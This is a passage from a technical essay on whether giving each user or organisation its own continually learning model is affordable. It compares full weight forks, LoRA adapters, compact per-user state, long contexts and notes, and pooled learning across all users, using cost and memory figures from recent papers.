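The model that kept everything it had learned did worse than the one that started afresh with each book. Just after a new book began, the continuously trained model often did worse than even the frozen one, because it had adapted to the previous books. It typically needed a few thousand tokens to gain a clear advantage. The models were tiny by current standards, and predicting the next word of a novel is a poor test of whether an AI can learn a job. But the result is evidence against assuming that a fork improves simply by accumulating updates.

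The experiment's results on computation are more encouraging. Updating the weights only every nth step took much less computation but gave up some of the improvement. After an update, the model's stored keys and values still come from the older weights, so Rannen-Triki and colleagues tested whether the model has to process its recent text again. Reusing the old keys and values worked about as well as recomputing them. A fork could therefore learn in the middle of a conversation without rebuilding its KV cache each time, at least when the changes are small.

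Learning a job probably takes more than one pass over a transcript. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with the founders of the start-up Engram, Dan Biderman describes giving models time away from their users to experiment with what they can do. Engram trains a model for each team of workers, mostly with adapters instead of full forks. If a fork generated 100 practice tokens for every token of real use, the example user's fork would generate 26 million practice tokens a day. Running 500 practice sessions in a batch on the four chips would lower the cost to about $0.75 per million tokens, calculated as before, but practice would still cost about $19 a day, seven times as much as the conversations.

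### One user, fifty people and thousands of agents

An organisation can spread these costs over its staff and software agents. The *RoofLang* figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how many of them it needs. When conversations are about 64,000 tokens long, the chips read 59 megabytes of cache for every token they generate, plus a share of roughly 850 gigabytes of weights. The table compares forks of different sizes with a public service that has 32,768 sequences in progress.

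| Who uses the fork | Sequences at once | Memory read per token | Compared with the public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 25 GB | 290 times |
| A firm of 50, with one agent each | 50 | up to 17 GB | up to 200 times |
| A company with 1,000 agents | 1,000 | 0.91 GB | 11 times |
| A company with 5,000 agents | 5,000 | 0.23 GB | 2.7 times |
| A company with 10,000 agents | 10,000 | 0.14 GB | 1.7 times |

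The firm of 50 gains little per token because its agents together use so many different experts that the chips may have to read most of the model's weights.

In dollars, the firm's position is much better. Its fork costs $128 for an eight-hour day, or $2.56 per employee. At a third of the bandwidth limit, the four chips would produce about 620 tokens per second, which is slow for each agent, and the tokens would cost about $7 per million. That is 46 times the public price, but it can still be affordable because the same work at the public price would cost the entire firm under $3 a day.

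A company with 16,384 sequences under way could run its fork as SemiAnalysis ran the public model, at the same $0.156 per million. With 5,000, it would pay two to three times as much. OpenAI regularly reached batches of more than 4,000 on its clusters, according to a 2023 SemiAnalysis report quoted by a reader of Erdil's post from that year. A company with 5,000 busy agents would have about as much simultaneous traffic as one of those clusters handled then. Training also gets cheaper per agent with more agents, since one update serves them all. These figures support Patel's view that the economics of personal weights "strongly favor big organizations".

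A fork never becomes cheaper per token than a shared model, however much traffic it has, because a provider could run the shared model at the same batch size. The fork is worth the extra cost only if its work is better by at least that much. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, a fork that costs $16 an hour pays for itself if it raises their output by 27%. For the firm of 50, the cost is 32 cents per employee per hour, so a gain of about half a percent is enough.

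That comparison favors forks because it leaves out what else the same money could buy. The lone user could buy 66 times as many tokens from the shared model and have it reason for longer or check its work. *Dynamic Evaluation* tentatively suggests that learning during use has helped about as much as using a model ten times the size. If that held for today's models, and a model ten times the size cost ten times as much per token, a fork would break even at a penalty of ten. In the table, this happens at about 1,100 simultaneous sequences. A large company could reach that number, but the firm of 50 could not unless each employee ran more than 20 agents.

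Engram's founders argue that learning can also cut the number of tokens a task needs. Biderman says a model that has learned how a company works can avoid rereading its documents and use 100 times fewer tokens. That saving would more than offset the lone user's 66-fold penalty if all tokens cost the same. But most of the saved tokens are ones the model would have read, and reading tokens in parallel costs far less than writing them one by one. Engram is also selling a product, and its results come mainly from adapters, so they are not evidence that anyone needs a fork.

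### Ways for one user to fill a batch

Speculative decoding is the most common way to use a lone user's idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each guess with probability p, and the draft model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

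(1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens. For a model that uses all its weights, *The economics of speculative decoding* says checking the extra guesses takes essentially no extra time, since the chip has to read the weights anyway. A penalty of 300 would then fall to about 90, ignoring the draft model's own computation.

A mixture-of-experts model gains less from speculative decoding, because the guessed tokens may need experts that the chip would not otherwise have read. *The economics of speculative decoding* calls this the "expert tax". If a model used 8 of 256 experts per token and chose them independently for each token, checking four guesses and the next token would involve about 38 different experts. That is 4.7 times as many as one token needs, to produce 3.4 tokens. Actual results are better, because neighbouring tokens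 often use the same experts, every token uses the attention layers, and the guesses share each pass's fixed delays.

Learning reduces the gain further. As a fork changes, a draft model trained to imitate the original model predicts the fork's output less accurately. If the acceptance rate fell from 80% to 60%, the yield would drop from 3.4 tokens per pass to 2.3. The provider would also have to retrain the draft model for each user.

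Another approach is parallel sampling, in which the model writes several answers at once and the user or a program picks the best. In Verma's batching test, generating 32 answers together took only about 16% longer than generating one. The extra answers are valuable when they can be checked reliably, such as by running tests on a piece of code, but they are worth little to someone who wanted one email. A user of the shared model can also ask for 32 answers, and pays less for each.

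The clearest exception to the penalty is a large group of agents working on one user's problem. If thousands of agents share the same fork, they fill its batch by themselves, and each update reaches all of them at once. Ten thousand agents generating 50 tokens per second each would cost about $280 an hour at the shared price of $0.156 per million tokens. Their attempts would also provide plenty of training data for the fork.

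Few people have a problem that justifies thousands of agents, so a swarm is unlikely to be the first commercial use of continual learning. A swarm needs private weights only if adapters cannot hold what its agents learn. The fork is cheap to serve only while the swarm is running, because a single question from the user afterwards would again have a batch size of one.

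## Can each user have a small learned part on top of shared weights?

If learning changes only a small part of the model instead of creating a full fork, the chips can still read the shared weights once for the whole batch and read only the small part separately for each user. The cost formula shows how small that part has to be.

### How much private data batching tolerates

Let P be the private state that the chips read to produce one token for one user, counted in weights. It includes the KV cache and anything the model has learned about that user. Putting P in place of the cache gives:

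cost per token ∝ the larger of A / C and N / (B × W) + P / W

In a very large batch, each user's share of reading the common weights, N / (B × W), is close to zero. Reading the private state then adds nothing to the cost as long as it takes no longer than the token's arithmetic, so P / W can be at most A / C. In other words:

P ≤ A ÷ (C / W)

Each user's allowance of private state is the number of active weights divided by the compute-to-bandwidth ratio. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion 8-bit weights per token, so at a ratio of 300 the allowance is about 120 million weights, or 120 megabytes.

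In smaller batches, even this much private state slows each step. At DeepSeek-V3's efficient batch size of 5,400, reading the shared weights already takes as long as the arithmetic, so 120 megabytes of private state per user would double the length of each step. With three times as many users, each step would take only a third longer than the arithmetic. Beyond the allowance, the hardware time per token rises roughly in proportion to the private state, so 1.2 gigabytes per user would require about ten times as much.

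The KV cache uses part of the allowance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 25 gigabytes of active weights, which gives an allowance of 83 megabytes. In the *RoofLang* example, the cache of a 64,000-token conversation takes 59 megabytes, leaving 24 megabytes for the learned part.

Sequences from the same user can share one read of the learned part, so the part can be larger when the user runs more sequences at once. On DeepSeek-V3, a team running 50 agents could have a learned part of about 6 gigabytes. With 5,400 agents, the limit reaches 671 gigabytes, the size of the whole model, and a company running that many could fill a fork's batch by itself.

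A simpler rule of thumb is that learning should change about a hundred times fewer parameters than the full model has. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, one hundredth is three times the allowance, so the rule is roughly right. For DeepSeek-V3, one hundredth of the total is 6.7 billion weights. If they were spread evenly over the experts, each token would use only about 370 million of them, again three times the allowance. But the chips would have to hold all 6.7 billion for each of 5,400 users, which takes 36 terabytes of memory, 54 times as much as the model itself.

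### How an adapter works

A LoRA adapter consists of two small trained matrices beside each of the model's large, frozen ones. If x is the input to a layer and M is a shared matrix with d rows and k columns, the output becomes

h = Mx + UVx

V has r rows and k columns, and U has d rows and r columns. (Papers on LoRA usually call V "A" and U "B".) V reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and U expands those into a correction to the layer's output. The product UV has the same shape as M, so an adapter can alter the effect of every weight in M, but only through r independent patterns of change.

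The two small matrices together have r × (d + k) weights. For a shared matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights, or 1/128 as many. Llama-3.1-8B has seven matrices of various shapes in each of its 32 layers, and rank-16 adapters for all of them have 42 million weights in total. At four bytes per weight, the file is 168 megabytes.

Real adapters are often about this size. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used models. The median rank was 16, three quarters of the adapters covered all seven kinds of matrix, and the median file for a model with 8 billion weights was 168 megabytes. Such an adapter takes 84 megabytes when loaded at two bytes per weight.

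The median adapter is somewhat too large for a single user, at 1.6 times the allowance of 27 million weights for a model that uses all of its 8 billion weights. To fit the allowance, the adapter for a square matrix of width d must have a rank below d / 600, which is about 7 at a width of 4,096 and 27 at a width of 16,384. Larger models therefore allow higher ranks, but people also choose higher ranks for them. Kliukovkin found a median rank of 64 for a model with 32 billion weights.

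Adapters remove most of the storage cost and loading time of a fork. Storing an 84-megabyte adapter costs less than a fifth of a cent per month, compared with $16 for a fork of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The connection that could load that fork in 1.2 seconds could load the adapter in well under a millisecond.

Training an adapter also takes less memory than training a fork. At the usual 16 bytes per trained weight, the median adapter needs about 0.7 gigabytes, while a fork of DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 25.6 terabytes. Training an adapter still requires running the text through the shared weights and holding the intermediate results in memory. But different users' training jobs can share the frozen weights, just as their conversations can. *Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one copy of a model serves many training jobs and conversations together. On Llama2-13B,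 the system trained four times as many adapters as the usual arrangement did on the same chips in the same time.

### Running thousands of adapters in one batch

If a server adds UV to M in advance, the adapter adds no work per token. But the merged weights suit only one user, so they have to be served as a separate fork of the model. To process different users in the same batch, the server has to keep each user's adapter separate from M.

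*InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how current systems combine shared weights with a small adapter for each user. At each layer, the server multiplies all users' inputs by the shared matrix in one operation. It then uses each user's adapter to calculate a correction and adds it to that user's part of the result. These per-user calculations involve little arithmetic, but a GPU handles thousands of small, different multiplications much less efficiently than one large one.

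Two systems made this practical. *Punica* (2023) introduced a GPU operation that calculates the corrections for many adapters at once and groups requests that use the same adapter. *S-LoRA* (2023) kept all the adapters in the server's main memory and copied only those in use into the pool of GPU memory that also held the KV caches. It served thousands of adapters from a single GPU, with up to four times the throughput of earlier software.

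These methods are now in ordinary use. Kliukovkin found that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, can load and unload adapters while running and process requests for different adapters together. Providers therefore do not need new chips to give their customers personal adapters.

The software still slows down when many adapters are active. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran vLLM on an H100 with a fixed batch of 256 requests. When the number of adapters rose from 8 to 128, the time per step for Mistral-7B rose from 36 to 80 milliseconds. If the adapters were the median size for such a model, reading the extra 120 would take only about 3 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth cannot explain the slowdown.

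Much of the slowdown arose because vLLM reserved enough GPU capacity for all 256 requests for every adapter, even if only a few requests used that adapter. Li and colleagues sized the reservation to the actual number of requests, and this alone raised throughput by a factor of 2.4. Even before this change, a step with 128 adapters took only 2.2 times as long as a step with 8, whereas the penalty for a fork can be a factor of 300.

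Personal adapters would be a harder test, because every request in the batch could need a different one. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems and found that the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten papers reported any run with 1,000 or more. Tests with large numbers of adapters often used random weights or copies of a few real adapters, as the 128-adapter test did. Demand is also concentrated on a few adapters at present. One provider with more than a thousand adapters for a model reported that the top five received over 70% of requests. Grouping requests by adapter works well for that traffic but would help little if a million people each had their own adapter.

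*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) discusses FastLoRA, a variant that does more arithmetic than a standard adapter but batches better, which is worthwhile when many users have different adapters. In mixture-of-experts models, a full set of adapters includes one for every expert, and *InfiniLoRA* moves the adapters to separate servers so that they do not take up memory that the model needs.

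Personal adapters also prevent providers from reusing some computation across users. If thousands of users start from the same instructions or document, a server can normally calculate the KV cache for that text once and reuse it. An adapter changes the keys and values, so a cache made with one user's adapter is generally invalid for another's. Some newer methods split the cache into a shared part and a small private part, but Kliukovkin found that nearly all such methods either change the model's output slightly or require specially trained adapters.

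### Designs that need less data per user

*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids training an adapter for each user. Instead, a second network, trained once on many people's data, reads a user's recent interactions and produces the adapter's weights. The system stores a fixed 8.7 megabytes per user. When new interactions arrive, the network combines them with this stored state and produces a new adapter, without going back over the user's history. An update took between 62 and 162 milliseconds, depending on the data and the chip.

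In tests with rank-8 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, WASP averaged 74% accuracy across three classification tasks, such as predicting how a user would tag a film, compared with 56% without personalisation and 65% with an adapter trained separately for each user. Gains in writing were much smaller. The average score for word overlap with what the user wrote rose from 0.360 to 0.370.

Another test supplied the interactions in chronological order. WASP mostly kept its advantage as the history grew, although on scientific abstracts, putting the full history in the prompt scored better on two of the four measures. These histories were short compared with what a job would produce. The average test user had written 70 product reviews or 114 abstracts, and the scored part of the sequence covered at most about 65,000 tokens. The earlier example user produces four times that much in ten minutes of generation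 each day.

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) stores facts in a different kind of model. DeepSeek's Engram architecture, which is separate from the start-up of the same name, adds a large lookup table to a transformer. The last few tokens determine which rows the model reads, and the model adds their contents to its calculations. To teach the model that a user's doctor is called Patel, Li changes the rows it reads after the words "my doctor is". The other rows and the rest of the network stay the same.

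Storing a hundred facts in a user's private rows takes 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for a personal adapter in the same experiments. Li paired the private rows with one adapter, shared by all users, that was trained to reason from facts about people in general. This combination answered 41% of indirect questions about the user's facts, while personal adapters answered 7%. Both methods answered direct questions about the facts almost perfectly.

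The table has serious limits as a way to learn. It depends on the wording of the question, so each expected phrasing needs its own entry. When a question required joining two stored facts, accuracy was only 13%. Recall fell to 35% when one user had 1,000 facts. The largest model Li tested had 1.22 billion weights.

Li also has not shown that the method works with batching. The test server writes one user's rows into the table, answers the request, and restores the original rows before handling the next request. Different users' rows cannot stay in the table together, because many users will have a fact that begins "my doctor is", and their rows would conflict. Li expects batching to require one additional lookup per Engram layer but did not measure this.

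*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to each user by adjusting its internal activations, without changing any weights. The system runs the model twice on one of the user's past exchanges, once with relevant material from that user's history and once with material from other people's histories. The difference between the activations in the two runs is a list of 4,096 numbers called a steering vector. When a new question arrives, the system finds the vectors from the most similar past exchanges and adds their average to the model's activations.

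Storing fewer than 100 vectors per user takes under 1 megabyte, compared with 18 for a rank-8 adapter. Using the vectors made generation 6% to 16% slower in tests on one H100. Quality improved only slightly. On a task that requires choosing the right web function for a user, accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.2% for three examples in the prompt. Fleet Pilot also puts past exchanges in the prompt, so it still needs a longer KV cache for each user.

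### Larger private parts

Test-time training makes some of a model's layers learn while the model reads. These layers compress the text into a fixed number of weights instead of adding to a KV cache. If only some layers learn, users can still share the rest as usual. The venture investor Tunguz argues that providers would have to serve a separate model to each person, which is true of a model in which all the weights change.

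The private-state rule applies to the layers that learn, and they have the advantage that P doesn't grow with the conversation. A learned state of 59 megabytes would take as long to read as the 64,000-token cache in the *RoofLang* example, and less time than the cache for any longer conversation. But the chip also has to write the changed weights back to memory, so updating after every token would roughly double the traffic. Tunguz cites research on small models in which test-time training was up to 2.7 times as fast as a standard transformer on long texts. That result is about text length, and is little help in estimating how many users a chip can serve together.

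Another approach is to train a full fork and store only the compressed difference between its weights and the original weights. The server runs the shared model for everyone and adds the effect of each fork's difference, as it does with adapters. Kliukovkin's review includes systems of this kind, such as DeltaZip, whose main test used 32 differences.

Compression makes such a fork smaller, but still too large for one person. If a system can reduce the difference to one bit per weight without losing what the fork learned, the difference takes up 1 gigabyte for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, which is 19 times the allowance. A team running 19 sequences at once could share each read of that gigabyte and stay within the allowance, whereas an uncompressed fork would need about 300 sequences.

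The table compares the sizes of these per-user parts with the 54-megabyte allowance for a model of that size. The recent designs used different models, so the sizes of their per-user parts are only a guide.

| Private part | Size per user | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Full fork | 16 GB | 300 times |
| Difference at one bit per weight | 1 GB | 19 times |
| Median public adapter, from Kliukovkin | 84 MB | 1.6 times |
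| Stored state in WASP, from Xie and colleagues | 8.7 MB | 16% |
| Steering vectors, from Du and colleagues | under 1 MB | under 2% |
| Lookup rows for 100 facts, from Li | 88 KB | 0.2% |

### What can a small add-on learn?

An adapter can match full training when the change full training would make has low rank. If the change needs more independent patterns than the adapter has, the adapter can only approximate it. How much this matters depends on how much there is to learn.

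A rough calculation suggests that one person's experience might fit in an adapter. Li cites an estimate that models store about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per weight during their initial training. At 2 bits, DeepSeek-V3's allowance of 120 million weights could hold about 250 million bits. In the experiment by Rannen-Triki and colleagues, a frozen model's prediction error was 2.26 nats (3.3 bits) per token, which is roughly the information in each token that the model could not predict. At that rate, the example user's 260,000 tokens a day would take about 290 days to fill the adapter, even if it memorised every word.

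The adapter could take longer to fill than estimated, because a large modern model predicts text better than the small ones in that experiment, and most of a working day is not worth memorising. It could also fill sooner. An agent that read 5 million tokens a day would reach the limit in 15 days, and an adapter that sees each fact only once or twice will probably store far less per weight than a model does in its initial training, which repeats common facts many times.

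Learning from success and failure needs much less capacity. If the only feedback on an attempt is whether it worked, each attempt provides at most one bit. A thousand attempts a day for a year would provide at most 365,000 bits, less than 1% of what the adapter could hold by the same estimate. The size of an adapter is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to learning skills by practice.

Adapters can learn a task well from a few thousand examples. Li and colleagues trained them on Llama-3.2-3B and raised accuracy from 38% to 90% on school science questions and from 6% to 44% on mathematical word problems. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose only from 45% to 53%, although that task had the most training examples, possibly because medicine requires more new knowledge while the other tasks draw more on abilities the model already has. But the experiment did not test training all the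 model's weights, which might have done no better.

Adapters also have trouble with rare details. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) updated personal adapters over five successive periods of a user's writing and found that the weights tended to capture general patterns and miss important details that seldom came up. The system therefore saves the examples that the adapter still predicts badly and retrieves them when relevant, which improved results by up to 23.2% over the adapter alone. Training only on selected interactions gave an 8% gain over training on all of them.

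Another weakness in Li's comparison was that the personal adapters could repeat facts but rarely reason from them. However, Li used a small model without instruction training. On four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights, personal adapters raised accuracy on indirect questions by 9 to 22 percentage points on average. A capable base model can apparently supply much of the reasoning that the adapter lacks.

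These shortcomings do not show that a fork would do better. A fork trained on the same conversations would get just as few examples of each rare detail, and Li did not test one on the same facts. Part of the problem may come from the training method or the lack of examples, and giving each user more weights would cost more without fixing that part.

Months of work experience probably combine several kinds of learning. Preferences, house style and practised skills need little storage and resemble the tasks on which adapters do well. An experienced employee also knows thousands of specific facts, such as why a client rejected an earlier design or which part of a program breaks when someone changes it. Kim and Kim's adapters missed details of this kind, which may be better kept in a written record. The case for full forks is stronger where the work involves mastering a large new body of knowledge,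 or where thousands of agents gather experience for the same organisation.

The first products sold as continual learning will probably update only a small set of weights for each user, or no weights at all. Many proposed methods never update the whole network, and an adapter could probably provide most of the benefit of those that do. Using adapters would also let providers keep their existing chips and most of their serving software.

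## Can an AI learn from experience without changing any weights?

Deployed AI agents already carry some experience from one session to the next, mostly as text. Coding agents commonly keep a file of notes about a project and read it at the start of each session. Chatbots save short facts about a user and insert them into the prompt. All users still share the same weights, so the provider can batch their requests as before. The provider's extra cost of processing this text is close to nothing for a page of notes, but for a long enough history it can exceed the cost of a private fork.

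### Notes, retrieval and long contexts

An agent that keeps notes has to decide what a later session will need to know, such as that a client wants invoices in German. A few thousand tokens of notes can cover weeks of work. Compaction is similar. When the model's context (the text it can take into account at once) is nearly full, the software replaces the older part with a summary.

Retrieval postpones the decision about what to put in the prompt until a question arrives. The software saves the original conversations and documents, searches them for each question, and includes only the best matches. In *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote separate search code for each user, based on that user's history, while the answering model stayed frozen. On a benchmark of product preferences, this method used 3,147 tokens per question and gave answers about as good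 as those from putting the recent history in the prompt, which used 32,512.

A model with a long context needs neither summaries nor searches, because the full record stays in the context. This avoids the loss of content that rewriting causes. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) describes a controlled comparison in which a system answered 67% of questions about long chat histories when it searched the original text, but only 45% when it searched facts that a model had extracted from the text. It cites another test in which a model compressed 2,000 facts about 37-fold in one pass, and 60% of the facts became irrecoverable. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen weights, cites the same loss and adds that rules for the agent's behaviour can disappear silently.

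*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's notes, small errors compound because each revision starts from the previous one. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems its notes came from. Keeping the raw records worked better than any rewriting scheme in that comparison.

*Continual Learning Bench* measured an agent's improvement over its score with no memory, as a percentage of the maximum possible improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4% with its full history in context and 18.2% with a notepad. But a longer context is not always better. In one company's test of its own retrieval product, which Kfir and Kfir also report, retrieval scored 71% and the full history 60%. Irrelevant text can distract a model, and the histories in that test averaged about 115,000 tokens.

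### What a long context costs

A full record requires a large KV cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's cache takes 70.272 kilobytes per token. For each token, the model stores 576 two-byte numbers in each of its 61 layers, which comes to 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes 66.1 gigabytes of memory with Llama-3.1-405B and 9.0 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3.

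The table compares DeepSeek-V3's cache at three lengths with a full fork at one byte per weight. The last column compares the data the chips read per token with the private-state allowance of about 120 megabytes.

| Private state | Memory occupied | Read for each new token | Multiple of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of 100,000 tokens | 7.0 GB | 7.0 GB | 57 |
| Context of 1 million tokens | 70 GB | 70 GB | 570 |
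| Context of 40 million tokens | 2.8 TB | 2.8 TB | 23,000 |
| Full fork with one user | 671 GB | 37 GB | 300 |

A cache of about 1,750 tokens, or three pages of text, fills the whole allowance. Beyond roughly 530,000 tokens, the chips read more data for the cache than they would for the active weights of a private fork. Beyond about 9.5 million tokens, the cache also takes up more memory than the fork. Storing each number in the cache in one byte instead of two would double all three lengths.

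The larger figures are extrapolations, since DeepSeek-V3 accepts only about 128,000 tokens. They also leave out the computation needed to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues say that attention typically takes up most of the running time when contexts are long.

Long contexts therefore reduce the gain from batching even though all users share the weights. An agent that learns a great deal about one user needs a lot of private state, which the provider can store as a cache or as changed weights. A cache grows with every day of work, while a fork of the weights stays the same size, but the fork also needs a cache for its current conversation.

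The provider also has to store the private state between visits or rebuild it. Kfir and Kfir estimate that a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant would build up 0.77 terabytes of cache in a year with a model like DeepSeek-V3. The text itself would take 49 megabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the cache would cost about $15 a month, slightly more than the $13 for storing a fork of that model.

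Storing only the text would cost a tenth of a cent, but the model would have to process 11 million tokens again before it could use the whole history. Kfir and Kfir propose keeping both the text and the saved caches. Their system would run the question separately with each past session's cache and then combine the answers. They have not yet measured how accurate the answers would be, and the model could not directly connect details from two sessions without processing the text of both again.

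Unlike caches and forks, text also outlasts the model. A cache works only with the weights that produced it, so each new version of the model makes all the saved caches useless. A fork's training does not carry over to a new model either. Notes and transcripts do carry over, and people can read, correct and delete them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists the lack of a reliable way to undo errors among the main drawbacks of continual fine-tuning.

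### How compression changes the comparison

Newer models need much less cache. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two techniques. Compression merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. Sparse attention then scores the merged entries for relevance and reads only the best matches in full. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

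*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* goes further by reusing one cache across several layers and storing most of it in four-bit numbers. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes per million tokens, about 1/79 as much as DeepSeek-V3's. If the design could be stretched to 40 million tokens, the cache would take 36 gigabytes, about an eighth of the size of a full fork of the same model at half a byte per weight. With DeepSeek-V3, a cache for the same number of tokens would be four times the size of a fork.

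Reading also takes less work, since each layer that uses sparse attention reads only 512 selected entries in full. Some layers must still scan short keys for the whole context to find those entries, so the work grows slowly with context length. Going from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per token by only a quarter. If that growth stayed linear, each token at a context of 40 million would take about 11 times the arithmetic it takes in a short conversation, compared with a penalty of about 300 times for a lone user's fork.

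Memory is still a constraint. At this model's efficient batch size of about 10,400, storing a million tokens for each user would take 9.3 terabytes of cache, enough to fill the memory of 32 Nvidia GB300 chips. DeepSeek-V3 has a smaller efficient batch size of 5,400, but its cache for contexts of the same length would fill more than 1,300 of these chips.

Selecting a few entries works well when the answer is in a particular place. It may work less well for a skill that depends on thousands of small experiences, none of which matters much alone.

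### How much experience fits in a context

How much work a given number of tokens can record depends mostly on whether the record is video or text. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, assumes that an agent records its screen twice a second and that each image takes 250 tokens. At that rate, a million tokens cover about half an hour of work, 10 million about six hours, and 10 billion eight months of recording around the clock.

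The same number of tokens covers much more time when the experience is recorded as text. Epoch AI suggests that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience, but its assumptions imply a little over a year. A worker who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 would get through about 35 million in a year. Reading 40,000 tokens a day for three years comes to about 44 million tokens, or 44 times what a million-token model accepts.

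But AI agents work faster than people. An agent that generates 50 tokens per second all day produces 44 million in about ten days. A context large enough for three years of a person's reading would therefore fill up in less than two weeks, unless the agent discarded most of its output.

Context lengths were growing about 30-fold a year when Epoch AI wrote, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted a million tokens. DeepSeek's model from September 2026 also accepts a million, so at least one leading developer has not kept up that pace. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind decided against releasing a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run. Models can also lose track of a task long before their context is full. In a simulated vending-machine business, some went off track and lost large sums of money.

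### Can notes carry a skill?

In Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, each in a line of saxophone students has only notes on earlier students' attempts, and those notes leave out nearly everything a student heard and felt. A long context loses much less because it keeps every attempt and correction, so it is more like a single student who keeps practising. The analogy is therefore a stronger argument against summaries than against full records.

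Those who expect text to be enough point out that people have to change their brains to learn partly because human working memory is so small, while a model can hold several books in its context at once. They also think models write poor notes because they have had little training in writing them. A developer could train this skill by having one instance finish a task and write notes, giving the notes to a fresh instance with a similar task, and rewarding the model for both results, with a penalty for long notes.

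The space for notes could also last until the next model arrives. If half of a million-token context is free for notes, and an agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens after each, the space would last 50 days. A newer model might by then be available to condense the notes and carry on. But current systems lose information when they condense notes, so the plan depends on the training working.

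Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to state the disagreement precisely. They value a memory by the number of bits it saves the model in predicting new data, and show that the same equation holds for contexts and for weights:

average saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the model's gain from learning what kind of answer to expect, which it can do even from an uninformative context. Decoding loss is how much worse the model does because it fails to make full use of the information in its memory. If all the data fit in the context, no information is missing, so fine-tuning can improve on the context by at most the decoding loss. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that loss was at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so changing the weights did help.

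In these terms, Patel claims that decoding losses will stay large for many skills, so a model could have every lesson in its context and still play badly. The opposing view is that better models will make these losses small. The equation also shows that weights have a clearer advantage when the experience no longer fits in the context and the agent has to discard some of it.

### Experiments on the same material

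*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave large models the same new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested them on questions that required inferences from it. Models generally used the information more flexibly when it was in the prompt, with some exceptions. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context. These results count against the idea that models always understand knowledge in their weights more deeply than information in the prompt. They also fit the earlier finding that models with personal adapters could repeat facts but rarely reason from them.

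For short lessons, editing a model's weights and putting examples in its prompt can be close substitutes. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), models with edited weights and no examples in the prompt did about as well as unedited models with eight examples. On school mathematics problems, the edits raised accuracy from 40.8% to 59.1%. A stock phrase telling the model to think step by step worked just as well (59.0%), and sixteen worked solutions in the prompt worked better (67.4%).

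Methods that update weights and methods that don't can give different results when the material changes over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* taught Qwen3-8B tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. A method that improved only the written prompt raised the financial score by almost 40%, but the score fell nearly to its starting level during the biology stage. A method that updated all the weights, while keeping the model close to its own earlier behaviour, ended at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

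Part of this forgetting comes from the test's design, which required a single prompt to cover every subject. A deployed agent could keep a separate file for each subject and open the one it needs. In another part of the study, where an agent's earlier actions changed its later tasks, a written playbook and fine-tuning both beat the untrained model at every length tested. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights in response to rewards, was the most effective way to replace outdated facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards.

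Organising experience into reusable skills is difficult even when the weights don't change. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that agents with skill files did about as well on average as agents that kept earlier tasks and feedback in context. Skill files helped with fixed procedures and rigid output formats but could hinder agents on open-ended tasks. Weaker models wrote many files and rarely reused them.

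Even the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* missed about three quarters of the possible improvement. The benchmark did not test any method that updates weights, so the shortfall could come from the limits of context or from current models' difficulty in drawing the right lesson from experience. A private fork would help with the first problem but could just as easily learn the wrong lesson.

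## Can one shared model learn from all its users at once?

A developer can avoid separate weights for each user by training one model on everybody's experience. If programmers in Oslo keep rejecting a certain kind of suggestion, the next version offers it less often to programmers everywhere. All users still share the same weights after each update, so the provider can keep batching their requests. The costs of pooled learning come from producing and installing each new version.

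### How a pooled update works

The company Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described two systems of this kind. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how its coding agent, Composer, learns from the people who use it. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the agent's work.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which are numbers that score what the model did.
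3. Training adjusts all the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
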